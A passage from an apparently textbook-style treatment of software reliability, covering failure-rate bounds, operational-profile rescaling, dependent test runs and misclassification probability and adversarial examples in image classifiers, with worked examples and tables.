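The bound is exact only if all faults have the same λ and T is at its worst value for that λ. Real faults differ widely in λ, and Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that the bound is about 4.2 times too high if the values of λ are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude. Their later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, obtains a less pessimistic bound by assuming that the failure rates follow a log-normal distribution, in which their logarithms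 follow a bell curve.

Two of the assumptions can fail without much harm in the long run. A bad repair may add a new fault, but that fault's contribution is also limited by the use since the repair. If programmers need d failures on average to diagnose each fault, the bound rises by a factor of d. Changes in use matter more, because a program that moves through different modes becomes less reliable each time it enters a new one, and the bound applies again only once the program has been through all of them.

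### Rescaling the bound with execution rates

The bound N/(eT) is the same for every usage distribution, which can make it look safer to rely on than it is. The faults that survive T runs are mainly those that the old use rarely triggered. After 1,000 runs by the alpine grower, the bound for the fan program's two faults is 2/(1,000e) = 0.00074, and that grower's θ is 0. The orchid grower who takes over the program still has θ = 0.0575, well above the bound. In field data from a commercial teleswitch, reliability fell suddenly after about a tenth of a year of use. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop suggests that the cause may have been the move from field trials to full operation.

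In that 2002 paper, Bishop adjusts the bound by measuring how often each part of the program runs under the old and the new use. The method makes four further assumptions:

- each fault lies in one segment of code;
- the fault causes failures in proportion to how often the machine executes that segment;
- every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault;
- the execution rates of the segments describe everything about the usage distribution that matters.

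If segment j runs r_j times per test and r′_j times per run in the new use, a fault in it becomes r′_j/r_j times as important. The chance that a given fault is in that segment is its length L_j divided by the program's length L. The bound therefore changes on average by the factor

S = Σ (L_j/L)(r′_j/r_j),

and the rescaled bound is S × N/(eT).

Suppose a program has an opening segment and two branches, each ten lines long. If the tests split evenly between the branches and the new users take one of them 99% of the time, S = (1 + 1.98 + 0.02)/3 = 1, because the increased use of one branch offsets the reduced use of the other. If the tests are split 99 to 1 and the new use is even, the less-tested branch runs 50 times as often as it did in testing, and S = 17.2. Bishop calls a test "fair" if it exercises each branch in proportion to the amount of code behind it, because S is then 1 for any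 new use. A perfectly fair test is rarely possible for real programs, since loops run a varying number of times and many decisions depend on one another. For example, no test can make a > 10 true half the time and a > 20 true 90% of the time.

Bishop tried the method on a reactor trip program from the PODS experiment. He ran 10,000 tests with each of three input distributions: uniform, normal (mostly values near the middle of the range), and bath-tub (mostly values near its ends). The table gives S for each change of distribution and the maximum S that his formula predicts for any change.

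| Inputs in testing | Even use | Bath-tub use | Normal use | Predicted maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.90 | 6.6 |
| Bath-tub | 3.20 | 1.00 | 6.17 | 10.0 |
| Normal | 114.86 | 345.97 | 1.00 | 1,059.3 |

Much of this program's logic checks for extreme values. Tests with mid-range inputs rarely run those checks, and six reachable segments never ran. For such a segment, Bishop replaces the measured rate of 0 with 1/(eT), since dividing by 0 would make the bound infinite.

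He then measured how often each of 12 known faults caused failures under each kind of input, and calculated how θ would fall during testing and then change when the inputs switched. Switching from normal to even inputs raised θ sharply, but it stayed under the rescaled bound, and switching the other way lowered it. The results for PREPRO, a European Space Agency program with 28 known faults, also agreed with the theory, which predicted factors of 1.1 in one direction and 3.8 in the other. This evidence comes from two programs with known faults, and he calculated the growth curves from measured failure rates rather than recording them during real debugging.

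The fan program is a counterexample. The machine reads the bad table entry in the last line, which runs once per run whatever the readings are. Counting four lines of equal weight, S for a change from even use to the orchid grower is (1 + 1 + 0.10 + 1.94)/4 = 1.01, so the method predicts practically no change. The expected values are very different:

| Runs under even use, with repairs | Rescaled bound | Expected θ for even use | Expected θ for the orchid grower | 22.6 × N/(eT) |
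|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0074 | 0.0056 | 0.0444 | 0.166 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 | 0.0046 | 0.0166 |

The orchid grower's θ is about six times the rescaled bound in both rows. Bishop acknowledges that a fault can cause more failures without any change in execution rates if failing values become more common, and his fourth assumption excludes this case. Multiplying N/(eT) by the density ratio, as in the last column, gives a valid bound without his four assumptions, because no failure region's weight can grow by more than that factor. This bound is looser, and computing it requires both densities instead of a count of executed segments.

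Even where the assumptions hold, S is an average over the places where faults might be, and all N faults could lie in the worst segment. Bishop suggests keeping realistic tests, rather than replacing them with fair ones, and adding tests for the least used segments, which can be tests of single modules. If a module test runs segment j another x_j times, r_j in the formula becomes r_j + x_j/T. In the example with the 99-to-1 split and T = 10,000, another 4,900 runs of the neglected branch would reduce S from 17.2 to 0.84. He also proposes recording execution rates after release, so that engineers can recalculate the bound when use changes.

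## Checking whether successive inputs are independent

Nelson's formula for n runs, (1 − θ)^n, assumes that each run's input is drawn independently from the usage distribution. A control program that reads a temperature ten times a second gets successive readings that barely differ, so if one reading makes it fail, the next probably will too.

*Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, Littlewood and Strigini's 1997 report for the European Space Agency, lists other reasons why failures cluster. A failed run may corrupt stored values that the next run uses, and after a failure under heavy load, the machine is probably still overloaded. Testers can also make runs dependent. *Estimating the probability of failure when software runs are dependent* (Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill, 2009) notes that testers often group test cases by function and, after a failure, run several similar cases to isolate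 the cause.

### A value that moves round a ring

Suppose a program reads a whole number from 0 to 999 and fails on 10 of these values. Between runs the number moves up or down by one with equal probability, and 0 and 999 count as neighbours. If all 1,000 values are equally likely at the start, they remain equally likely on every later run. The failure probability θ is therefore 0.01 whichever 10 values fail, and n runs produce 0.01n failures on average, as independent draws would.

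The wait for the first failure is another matter. Independent draws take 100 runs on average. For the moving value, consider two neighbouring failing values that are L steps apart, and let h(k) be the average number of steps to reach either of them from a value k steps above the lower one. The first step leads to k − 1 or k + 1, so

h(k) = 1 + ½h(k − 1) + ½h(k + 1), with h(0) = h(L) = 0.

The solution is h(k) = k(L − k). Its average over the L − 1 working values in between is

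L(L + 1)/6.

If the ten failing values are evenly spaced, L = 100 and the average wait is 1,683 steps. If they are adjacent, the other 990 values form a single stretch with L = 991, and the average wait is 163,845 steps.

| | Independent draws | Moving value, failing values evenly spaced | Moving value, failing values adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average wait for first failure from a random working value | 100 | 1,683 | 163,845 |
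| Average number of failures in a row | 1.01 | 1 | 10 |
| Average number of successes in a row | 100 | 99 | 990 |
| Chance that the run after a failure also fails | 0.01 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Chance of 1,000 runs without failure | 0.004% | 50% | 94% |

The average number of runs from one failure to the next is 100 in every column, so the mean time between failures does not distinguish the three cases. With adjacent failing values, nine failures in ten are followed immediately by another, and the rest are followed by an average of 990 successful runs. Failures cluster even when the failing values are evenly spaced, because half the time the input is back at the same failing value two runs after a failure. Most gaps between failures are therefore very short and a few are very long, and a random starting point usually falls in a long one.

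The estimate f/n is still unbiased if the starting value is random, but it can be nearly useless. When the failing values are adjacent, a test of 50,000 runs produces 500 failures on average, yet 63% of such tests produce none.

### Bishop's reactor-trip programs

Real faults can behave the same way. Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, studied known faults in two Fortran programs, TRIPC and TRIPV, from the PODS experiment on software diversity. Both programs implemented a UK Atomic Energy Authority specification for when to shut down a reactor.

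In one set of tests, he drew a new input from a uniform distribution for every run. The survival times, meaning the numbers of successful runs before a failure, fitted a constant failure probability. The lengths of the failure sequences fitted one for only about half the faults. The other faults corrupted variables that the program carried from one run to the next.

In the other set, he changed every input on each run by a random step, a small percentage of its range. The failure probability θ hardly changed, but the survival times now followed a power law. The chance of surviving exactly n runs was proportional to n^(−k), with k between 1.2 and 1.8 depending on the fault. The longer the program had worked, the less likely it was to fail on the next run.

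Bishop compared this with coin tossing, where the time a gambler takes to return to zero winnings follows a power law with k = 1.5. The comparison fails for long waits because an input, unlike winnings, has a finite range r. With steps of average size s, a random walk crosses the range in about (r/s)² runs, after which the program's chance of failing should settle at a constant. For steps of 10% of the range, that takes about 100 runs. His experiments agreed, and the constant was much smaller than θ.

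His explanation starts from the contiguous failure regions mentioned earlier, which he found by plotting 15 two-dimensional slices of the input domain around a failing input for each of the 30 faults. While a program is working, its inputs lie outside the region, and its next run can fail only if they are within one step of the edge. How often a working program fails therefore depends on the region's surface area and the step size, whereas under independent draws it depends only on the region's volume. For small steps, the average number of successes in a row is inversely proportional to the surface area times the step size. After a long period without failure, the expected remaining time to failure is roughly inversely proportional to the surface area times the square of the step size.

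On the ring, the "surface" is the number of places where a failing value borders a working one. Ten separate failing values have 20 such borders and a block of ten has 2, so the average run of successes differs by a factor of ten.

Bishop also simulated a failure region that filled 10% of the input space, with steps of at most 3% of the range. Independent draws would give an average of nine successes in a row. In the simulation, the expected number of further successes was over 100 at the first success after a failure, over 1,000 after 100 successes, and eventually over 5,000. He concluded that failures are likely to come in bursts and that restarting a failed program will help little while its inputs stay similar. Rapidly changing inputs shorten the time to the next failure, so an aircraft's software is more likely to fail during an aborted landing than in level flight.

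The evidence is limited because the application was fairly simple and many of the faults were large ones found during development. He admits that these faults are unlike those that remain in software in service.

He suggested that testers could take larger steps than normal, up to the width of the smallest credible failure region, and scale up the survival time in proportion. On the ring with ten adjacent failing values, taking steps of 10 instead of 1 reduces the average number of successes in a row from 990 to 99, so multiplying by 10 gives the correct figure. But the average wait from a random start falls from 163,845 runs to 1,683, and multiplying that by 10 gives only about a tenth of the true wait. This error is on the safe side because it makes the software look less reliable than it is.

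### What a clean test is worth

By the zero-failure rule, a program with θ = 0.01 has only a 1% chance of completing 459 independent runs without a failure. When the test input is the moving value on the ring, that chance rises to 66% if the failing values are evenly spaced and 96% if they are adjacent. Reducing it to 1% would take about 8,900 runs if they are evenly spaced and 873,000 if they are adjacent, and a tester who has seen no failures doesn't know which arrangement applies.

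Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model by the statistician Jerome Klotz that adds one number to θ, the probability ρ that a run fails if the previous run failed. The chance of n clean runs is then

(1 − θ) × (1 − (1 − ρ)θ/(1 − θ))^(n−1).

When ρ = θ, the runs are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − θ)^n. For a 99% claim that θ is below 0.001, it gives these test lengths:

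| ρ | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 4,603 |
| 0.5 | 9,198 |
| 0.9 | about 46,000 |
| 0.99 | about 460,000 |
| 1 | no number is enough |

The length grows roughly as 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ = 1, a sequence that starts with a success never fails, so only the first run carries information.

Even this correction can be too small. The ring with adjacent failing values has ρ = 0.9, and the formula gives a 62% chance of 459 runs without a failure, but the true chance is 96%. Klotz's model assumes that the next outcome depends only on the last one, but on the ring a long series of successes also makes it more likely that the current value is far from the failing ones. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that the model cannot represent dependence over longer periods.

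Their main result concerns an assessor who thinks independence likely but isn't certain of it. Suppose the assessor starts with these beliefs:

- 60% that θ = 0.00005 and runs are independent;
- 35% that θ = 0.001 and runs are independent;
- 5% that θ = 0.001 and ρ = 1.

As clean runs accumulate, the probability of the good program changes as follows:

| Clean runs | Probability that θ = 0.00005 |
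|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 88% |
| 50,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 7% |

The good program would fail about five times in 100,000 independent runs, so that many runs without a failure suggest that the tests cannot reveal one. Salako and Zhao show that the same thing happens with any continuous prior belief about θ. If the assessor gives positive dependence any weight at all, worst-case confidence in the target eventually falls towards zero as failure-free runs accumulate. They suggest that the tests may have been too easy or that the oracle may have missed failures. Doubts about negative dependence, where a failure makes the next run less likely to fail, have no noticeable effect.

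This is the worst case among beliefs that fit the assessor's stated doubts, so a more specific belief could give a higher figure. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the method to tests with failures and find that, in some scenarios, testing without failures gives less confidence than testing with some failures.

### Looking for dependence in the test record

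If a test has produced enough failures, the tester can check the order in which they occurred. Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill count the pairs of successive outcomes and compare them with the numbers expected under independence. Suppose a record contains 1,000 pairs, of which 100 begin with a failure and 100 end with one:

| Pair | Observed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| failure, failure | 40 | 10 |
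| failure, success | 60 | 90 |
| success, failure | 60 | 90 |
| success, success | 840 | 810 |

For each row, the tester squares the difference and divides by the expected number. The sum is 90 + 10 + 10 + 1.1 = 111.1. Independent runs would give a sum above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the tester rejects independence. The estimate of θ does not change. A failure follows a success with probability 60/900, and a success follows a failure with probability 60/100. A process that switches at those rates fails on 10% of its runs, the same proportion as the simple count gives.

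Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill applied such tests to three applications and found dependent runs in two of them. They also tested longer sequences, which matters on the ring with evenly spaced failing values. On that ring, one failure never directly follows another, but pairs of successive outcomes look almost independent unless the record is very long. Counts of three successive outcomes would show the dependence, because after a failure and then a success, the next run fails half the time.

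The check needs many failures. By the usual rule, the expected number of pairs of successive runs that both fail should be at least 5, which takes about 5/θ² runs, or 50,000 for θ = 0.01 and five million for θ = 0.001. A record with no failures cannot show whether runs are independent, so for a very reliable program the tester has to judge independence from how the system works.

### Choosing a longer run

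The simplest remedy is to define a run as a period of use that is independent of the next one. For a spacecraft, a run may be a whole mission. For an emergency shutdown system, it may be a whole demand, including every sensor reading from the start of the incident until the plant is safe. Salako and Zhao consider it reasonable to assume independence when demands are rare and the system and its surroundings return to a fresh state between demands.

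Suppose a mission consists of 1,000 readings. Claiming with 99% confidence that fewer than one mission in 1,000 fails takes 4,603 failure-free missions, or 4.6 million readings. If the readings were independent, the same claim would require showing that fewer than one reading in a million fails, which also takes 4.6 million failure-free readings. Testing by mission therefore takes no more running time, but it does take 4,603 realistic starts. The same missions also show that θ per reading is below 0.001, however the readings within a mission depend on each other, because the average chance that a reading fails cannot exceed the chance that its mission contains a failure. Showing this by mission takes 1,000 times as many readings as the 4,603 that would be enough if they were drawn independently.

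A few very long sequences take less work to set up but are riskier. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some missions may have a high failure rate and others a low one, for unknown reasons, and a handful of sequences may all be of the same kind.

If whole missions are impractical, the tester can restart the program with freshly drawn values before each run. This requires only the 4,603 runs, but every stored variable must start with a value that occurs in real use. For a telephone switch, which stores calls in progress and billing records, the best way to reach a realistic state may be to run it under load for a while. Testers then leave it running and treat only calls far apart in time as independent samples. The necessary gap depends on how quickly the inputs change. Bishop estimates that a value that moves by a thousandth of its range in each run needs about a million runs to cross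 that range, so 459 well-separated samples would take 459 million runs.

Testers can get whole input sequences from a simulator or from recordings of an existing plant. A simulator can feed the program sensor values that respond to its outputs, but it may leave out something that affects the program. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a simulator runs slower than real time, so messages arrive one at a time, whereas in service several would be waiting and the program would have to choose between them. Recordings are realistic, and the old control system can serve as the oracle, but there may be too few recordings. If a plant's shutdown system has had to act ten times, the recordings provide only ten test cases.

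Testers of a continuously running program can instead count each burst of failures as one event. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this when the first failure would end the mission and the bursts are far apart. On the ring with adjacent failing values, the bursts are often close together, because an input that has just left the failing block re-enters it on the next step half the time. The tester would have to see a long series of successes before counting a new burst.

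The length of a burst can matter as much as its frequency. Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues argue in *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software* that the failure of a control system has to be defined over successive runs, because the equipment can usually tolerate a short burst of wrong outputs. If a machine tolerates five wrong outputs in a row, evenly spaced failing values on the ring never harm it, although θ = 0.01. If the failing values are adjacent, 5 bursts in 16 exceed that limit.

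## Describing where a neural network misclassifies

A neural network classifier takes an input such as an image and returns one label from a fixed list. It computes a score for every label through a long series of multiplications and additions, and returns the label with the highest score. The numbers it multiplies by, its weights, come from training, during which an algorithm adjusts them again and again to reduce the errors on labelled examples. After training the weights stay fixed and the same image always gets the same label, so Nelson's definitions apply:

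| Nelson's model | Image classifier |
|---|---|
| Program | The network with its trained weights |
| Input domain D | All images of the size that the network accepts |
| Oracle | The true label, usually assigned by a person |
| Failure set F | All images that get a wrong label |
| Usage distribution P | How often each image arrives in use |
| Failure probability θ | Misclassification probability per input (pmi) |
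| Estimate f/n | Test error, the share of wrong labels in a test set |

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet20 network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The network mislabelled 1,384 of the 10,000 photographs reserved for testing. The estimate of θ is therefore 0.138, with a standard error of 0.0035, for a user whose photographs come from the same source as the test set.

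### Where the mapping breaks

The fault in the squaring key was the "16-bit" in its second line. A network that labels a cat as a dog has no such faulty line, because the error results from many weights acting together. The network's code does the same arithmetic for every image, so Shimeall and colleagues' reachability condition holds on every run and can't distinguish the failing images from the others. Aghababaeyan and colleagues call the notion of a fault "elusive" in neural networks and count groups of similar errors instead.

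Many inputs also have no right label. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 values from 0 to 255, which allows about 10^7398 different images, nearly all of which look like static. The count ratio n_F/N has no meaning for such a domain. The weighted sum still works because static has practically no weight in real use, but blurred photographs that could show a cat or a dog do occur. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, assume that every image has one true label, and Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, point out that their definition of error does not cover images with uncertain labels. One way to include them is to let y_i be the share of people who would reject the network's answer. If 70% of people see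 a cat and 30% a dog, the answer "cat" counts as 0.3 of a failure. No classifier can do better on that image, so θ has a minimum above zero.

Programs and networks differ most in how they are repaired. A programmer can correct one table entry in the fan program and leave the other 399 alone, but engineers correct a network mainly by training it further, which can change every weight. Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped the images that ResNet20 mislabelled by similarity. For each of the ten largest groups, they added 85% of the images to the training set, retrained the network and tested it on the other 15%. On average, the retrained networks correctly labelled 69% of the held-out images and 30% of the images in the other groups, all of which the original network had mislabelled. For a second network the figures were 67% and 28%.

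These percentages can only show improvement, since the original network mislabelled every image in the groups. They omit images that the original network labelled correctly but the retrained one mislabels. The tester therefore needs fresh inputs from P, as after any repair. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound N/(eT) doesn't apply to retraining, because it requires that removing one fault leave the failure rates of the others unchanged.

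### How a small failure set can be close to almost every input

A network's decision boundary separates the images it labels "cat" from those it labels "dog". The network misclassifies images that lie between this boundary and the true one, and correctly labelled images may lie very close to them. A slight change to a correctly labelled image can push it across the boundary and cause an error. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples and have found them close to most test images, even for networks with a low test error.

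Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain how the two findings fit together. In their simplest case the decision boundary is flat, so the failure set is everything on one side of a plane, a half-space. Take a correctly labelled image whose values run from 0 to 1, and add random noise to each value, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ = 0.1. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the plane can carry the image across. That part is also normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1, however many values the image has. If 1% of the noisy copies get a wrong label, the distance to the plane must be

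d = −σ Φ⁻¹(0.01) = 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23,

where Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33 is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability 0.01. The whole noise vector is much longer. With n values, its typical length is σ√n:

| Image | Number of values | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the nearest error | Average change per value at that distance, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
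| One colour pixel | 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 34 |
| 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 5.5 | 0.23 | 1.1 |
| 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 39 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

For the largest image, 99% of random changes of length 39 cause no error, but a change of length 0.23 in the right direction causes one. Nearly all of a random change's length lies parallel to the plane. An attacker who knows the right direction can spread a change so thinly over 150,528 values that nobody would notice it.

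Real decision boundaries are curved, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes). For each test image they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies failed, then searched for the nearest error by moving the image step by step in the direction that most increased the network's error. Most images lay close to the prediction for a flat boundary, but individual images can differ from it. For a photograph of a panda, with σ = 0.08, 0.1% of the noisy copies were labeled "miniature poodle", and the formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246. The search found one at 0.189, but a search that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

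A flat boundary is in fact the most favourable case. If the inputs themselves follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the failure set has probability θ, then the share of inputs within a distance ε of the failure set is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(θ) + ε/σ),

with equality for a half-space. For θ = 0.01 this gives 9% of inputs within σ, 37% within 2σ, 75% within 3σ and 99% within 4.65σ. Two randomly drawn inputs with 3,072 values are typically 78σ apart. By that standard, a failure set with 1% of the probability is close to almost every input, whatever its shape.

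Test error measures the probability of the failure set, not its distance from ordinary inputs. A user who draws images from P still gets the right label 99 times in 100, but an attacker can choose images to which P gives practically no weight. Neither θ nor the bounds for moving from one usage distribution to another therefore limit how often the attacker succeeds. The usual measure is the adversarial risk, the probability that an input drawn from P lies within distance ε of a misclassified input. At ε = 0 it equals θ.

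### An experiment with two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, chose a task in which the correct label of every input is certain. The inputs are points in 500 dimensions, each on one of two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to determine which.

"Adversarial Spheres" (Gilmer et al., 2018) describes a network trained on 50 million random points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. It made no errors on 20 million new random points, so by the zero-failure rule its failure probability θ is below 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ with 99% confidence. Gilmer et al. then searched for errors from random starting points on the inner sphere, staying on that sphere so that every point they reached was a possible input. The nearest error they found was on average 0.18 from the starting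 point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the same sphere were 1.25 apart.

The explanation is again geometric. Of all failure sets with a given probability, the one that keeps the greatest average distance from the rest of the sphere is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a plane. Even for a cap, the average distance is only about

Φ⁻¹(1 − θ)/√n.

With n = 500, this limit is 0.10 for θ = 0.01, 0.21 for one error in a million and 0.30 for one in 100 billion. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs with training sets of various sizes, and the distances they measured were all close to this limit. Some networks appeared to exceed it slightly because the search does not always find the nearest error.

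The number of dimensions matters. The same search found no errors in fewer than 100 dimensions, though this does not prove there were none. The size of the training set also matters. Gilmer and colleagues tried a simpler network whose boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients, and it makes no errors only if they all lie in a known range. With 50 million training points they all did, and the network had no adversarial examples. With one million, more than 300 were outside the range, although the estimated failure probability was no more than 10⁻¹¹. The difference would not matter to someone who only needed to classify random points.

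### Whether natural images behave like the spheres

Probability on a sphere is spread evenly in every direction, but photographs are not like that. Gilmer and colleagues noted this difficulty with MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28-pixel handwritten digits that vary much more in some directions than in others. A half-space across the direction of greatest variation could hold 1% of the digits and still be 6.59 away from the average digit. A network they trained had a similar test error of 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away. The digits would allow a classifier whose errors were about five times farther away, so geometry alone cannot explain how close the network's errors are.

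Later researchers measured this room for improvement on larger collections. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) uses samples to estimate how close a failure set of a given probability must be to the other images, and concludes that this closeness is not the only cause of adversarial examples. Prescott and colleagues improved the estimate by trying half-spaces as failure sets. On CIFAR-10, with each value allowed to change by up to 8/255, they found that more than 93% of images could in principle have no error within reach, even with an imperfect classifier. The best earlier estimate was about 82%. These results show that such failure sets exist, but not whether any training method could produce them. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that these limits cannot be understood without the labels, which calculations from the images alone omit.

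Some theorems state that adversarial examples are inevitable for every classifier, but they assume that each class of images is spread out over the space of possible images. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that if a robust classifier exists, most of the probability of the data must lie in regions of very small volume. Natural images probably meet that condition, since people easily recognise slightly altered photographs.

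Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested both sides in 2026 with photographs of seeds, photographs of food and pictures from ten image generators. They reduced each picture to several resolutions, which changed the number of values but not the content, and estimated the volume of the smallest box around each class. The boxes were tiny and shrank faster than exponentially as the number of values grew. At such volumes, the lower bound from the inevitability theorems is negative and therefore uninformative. The volume estimates are not very reliable, however, because the classes had too few pictures. The researchers added between 36 and 100 altered copies of each original, and these copies probably occupy less volume than new pictures would.

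The same team then attacked 192 networks, each trained at a single resolution from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and found adversarial examples easier to make at higher resolutions. For an EfficientNet trained on adversarial examples as a defence and tested on the seed photographs, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images fell from 0.000667 at the lowest resolution to 0.0000219 at the highest. Multiplying by the number of values and taking the square root gives the total length of the change, which was 2.9 at the lowest resolution, 1.8 at 128 × 128 and 3.2 at the highest. The half-space calculation predicts a roughly constant length like this, even with 39 times as many values.

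So these images are not spread out as the theorems assume, yet the networks behave much as the theorems would predict. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in the data or in the way networks are built. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that sphere geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples. The sphere experiment shows that a very low θ and nearby errors can occur together, but whether they must do so for photographs is undecided.

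### Grouping errors by what the images show

Distances in pixel space do little to help an engineer predict which users will encounter the errors. A description such as "white vehicles against a bright sky" is more useful, and the engineer can estimate what share of use it covers. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, cite a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect the white side of a tractor-trailer against a bright sky. They attribute many errors to combinations of features that are rare in the training data.

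Aghababaeyan and colleagues looked for such groups automatically. They collected every training and test image that a network mislabelled and used a second network, VGG-16, to turn each image into 512 numbers describing features such as shape and colour. They added the true label and the first network's wrong label, reduced the number of dimensions, and ran an algorithm that groups densely packed points and leaves out isolated ones. Across six combinations of network and image collection, they found between 85 and 187 groups.

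ResNet20 had 177 groups of misclassified images. Of its 1,384 errors on the test set, 78 belonged to no group, and the other 1,306 average about seven per group. An average group therefore contributes about 0.0007 to the failure probability θ, and repairing one completely would lower the estimate from 0.1384 to 0.1377. Only the test images count here, because the training images are not a sample of the inputs the network receives in use.

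The retraining experiment partly supports the grouping. The gain was more than twice as large within the retrained group as in the others, which suggests that images in one group fail for related reasons. But the groups also depend on the features VGG-16 extracts and on the clustering algorithm's settings, which the researchers chose partly by eye.

People have to label the images, so the next step is to find as many groups as possible with few labels. *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) trains a simple statistical model to rank unlabelled images by how likely the network is to mislabel them. The model uses the network's scores, the labels of the most similar training images, and words that describe each image. For each word, such as the name of an object in the scene, it records how often the network mislabelled training images that the word fits.

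They applied the 2021 clustering method to three networks and published the result as a detection rate, the number of groups found divided by the number of images tested or by the total number of groups, whichever is smaller. With 1% of the test images, the rates were between 0.75 and 0.81. The share of all groups found was much lower:

| Image collection | Groups | Found with 1% of the test images | Found with 12% of the test images |
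|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 319 | 75 (24%) | 309 (97%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 690 | 78 (11%) | 511 (74%) |
| ImageNet | 5,801 | 405 (7%) | 3,249 (56%) |

On ImageNet, 12% is 6,000 labelled images, and nearly half the groups remained undiscovered. The best of the five competing methods found about 2,960. All of these methods are debug testing in Frankl and colleagues' sense, so the share of failures among the chosen images does not estimate θ.

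Testers can also generate images instead of selecting them. Dola and colleagues' method learns a compact description of the training images, in which each image is a point and ordinary images lie near the centre. It then generates images from a thin outer shell, systematically covering the combinations of features there. In one of their examples, the shell holds about 0.0001 of the probability. Even if the network failed on every image from the shell, θ for images like the training data would rise by only about 0.0001. The same failures could raise θ much more on a road where white trucks and bright skies are common.

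Zohdinasab (2024), in *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, places generated inputs on a map whose axes are features that people can interpret. A search program alters inputs until the network fails or nearly fails, and keeps the worst input found for each cell, or combination of features. One of her tools focuses the search on a chosen cell, for instance when a combination that was rare during development turns out to be common in use. A failing input proves that failures exist in its cell, but to calculate their contribution to θ, an analyst also needs the cell's share of use and the proportion of its ordinary inputs that fail, which cell-based assessment methods try to estimate.

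### One network under several distributions

Ford and colleagues measured in 2019 how the accuracy of a single network changes when its images do. They used Inception v3, an ImageNet network from 2016, and altered the test images in ways that leave the true label unchanged, each at five levels of severity. They also trained a second version on images with added random noise. The table gives the percentage of correct labels, averaged over the five levels:

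| Change to the images | Ordinary training | Training with added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| Fog | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| JPEG compression | 56.2 | 63.6 |
| Contrast | 45.2 | 39.0 |
| Random noise | 40.3 | 67.5 |
| Out-of-focus blur | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Zoom blur | 31.6 | 33.0 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 26.4 | 39.4 |

θ for the ordinary network ranges from 0.31 to 0.74 with the weights unchanged. These figures are for an old design, and newer networks will have different ones.

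Which version is better also depends on the user's images. Training with noise helped in most rows but made the network worse in fog and at altered contrast. If a user's images were a mix of foggy and JPEG-compressed ones, the noise-trained version would make fewer errors unless more than 55% were foggy. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training similarly reduced accuracy from 85% to 55% under the most severe contrast change.

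Some changes of distribution are hard to see. At the strongest level of random noise, the noise-trained version labelled 57% of the images correctly when the researchers added the noise just before running the network. On a published copy of the same test, whose noisy images had been saved as JPEG files, it labelled 10% correctly. In one example the label changed from "space shuttle", with a score of 99%, to "submarine". A test set therefore has to match real use in file format and compression as well as in subject and weather.

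## Estimating a classifier's failure probability cell by cell

To claim with 99% confidence that a classifier mislabels fewer than one input in 1,000, a tester needs to see it classify 4,603 labelled inputs without an error, and people usually have to supply the labels. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to test many more inputs with each label. Inputs very close to a labelled one should have the same label, so a tester can generate thousands of them and check the network's answers without further labelling by people. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to larger images and tried it on robots.

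Both papers estimate the pmi, a classifier's θ, with Brown and Lipow's weighted sum, taken over many thousands of small cells:

pmi = Σ w_i λ_i,

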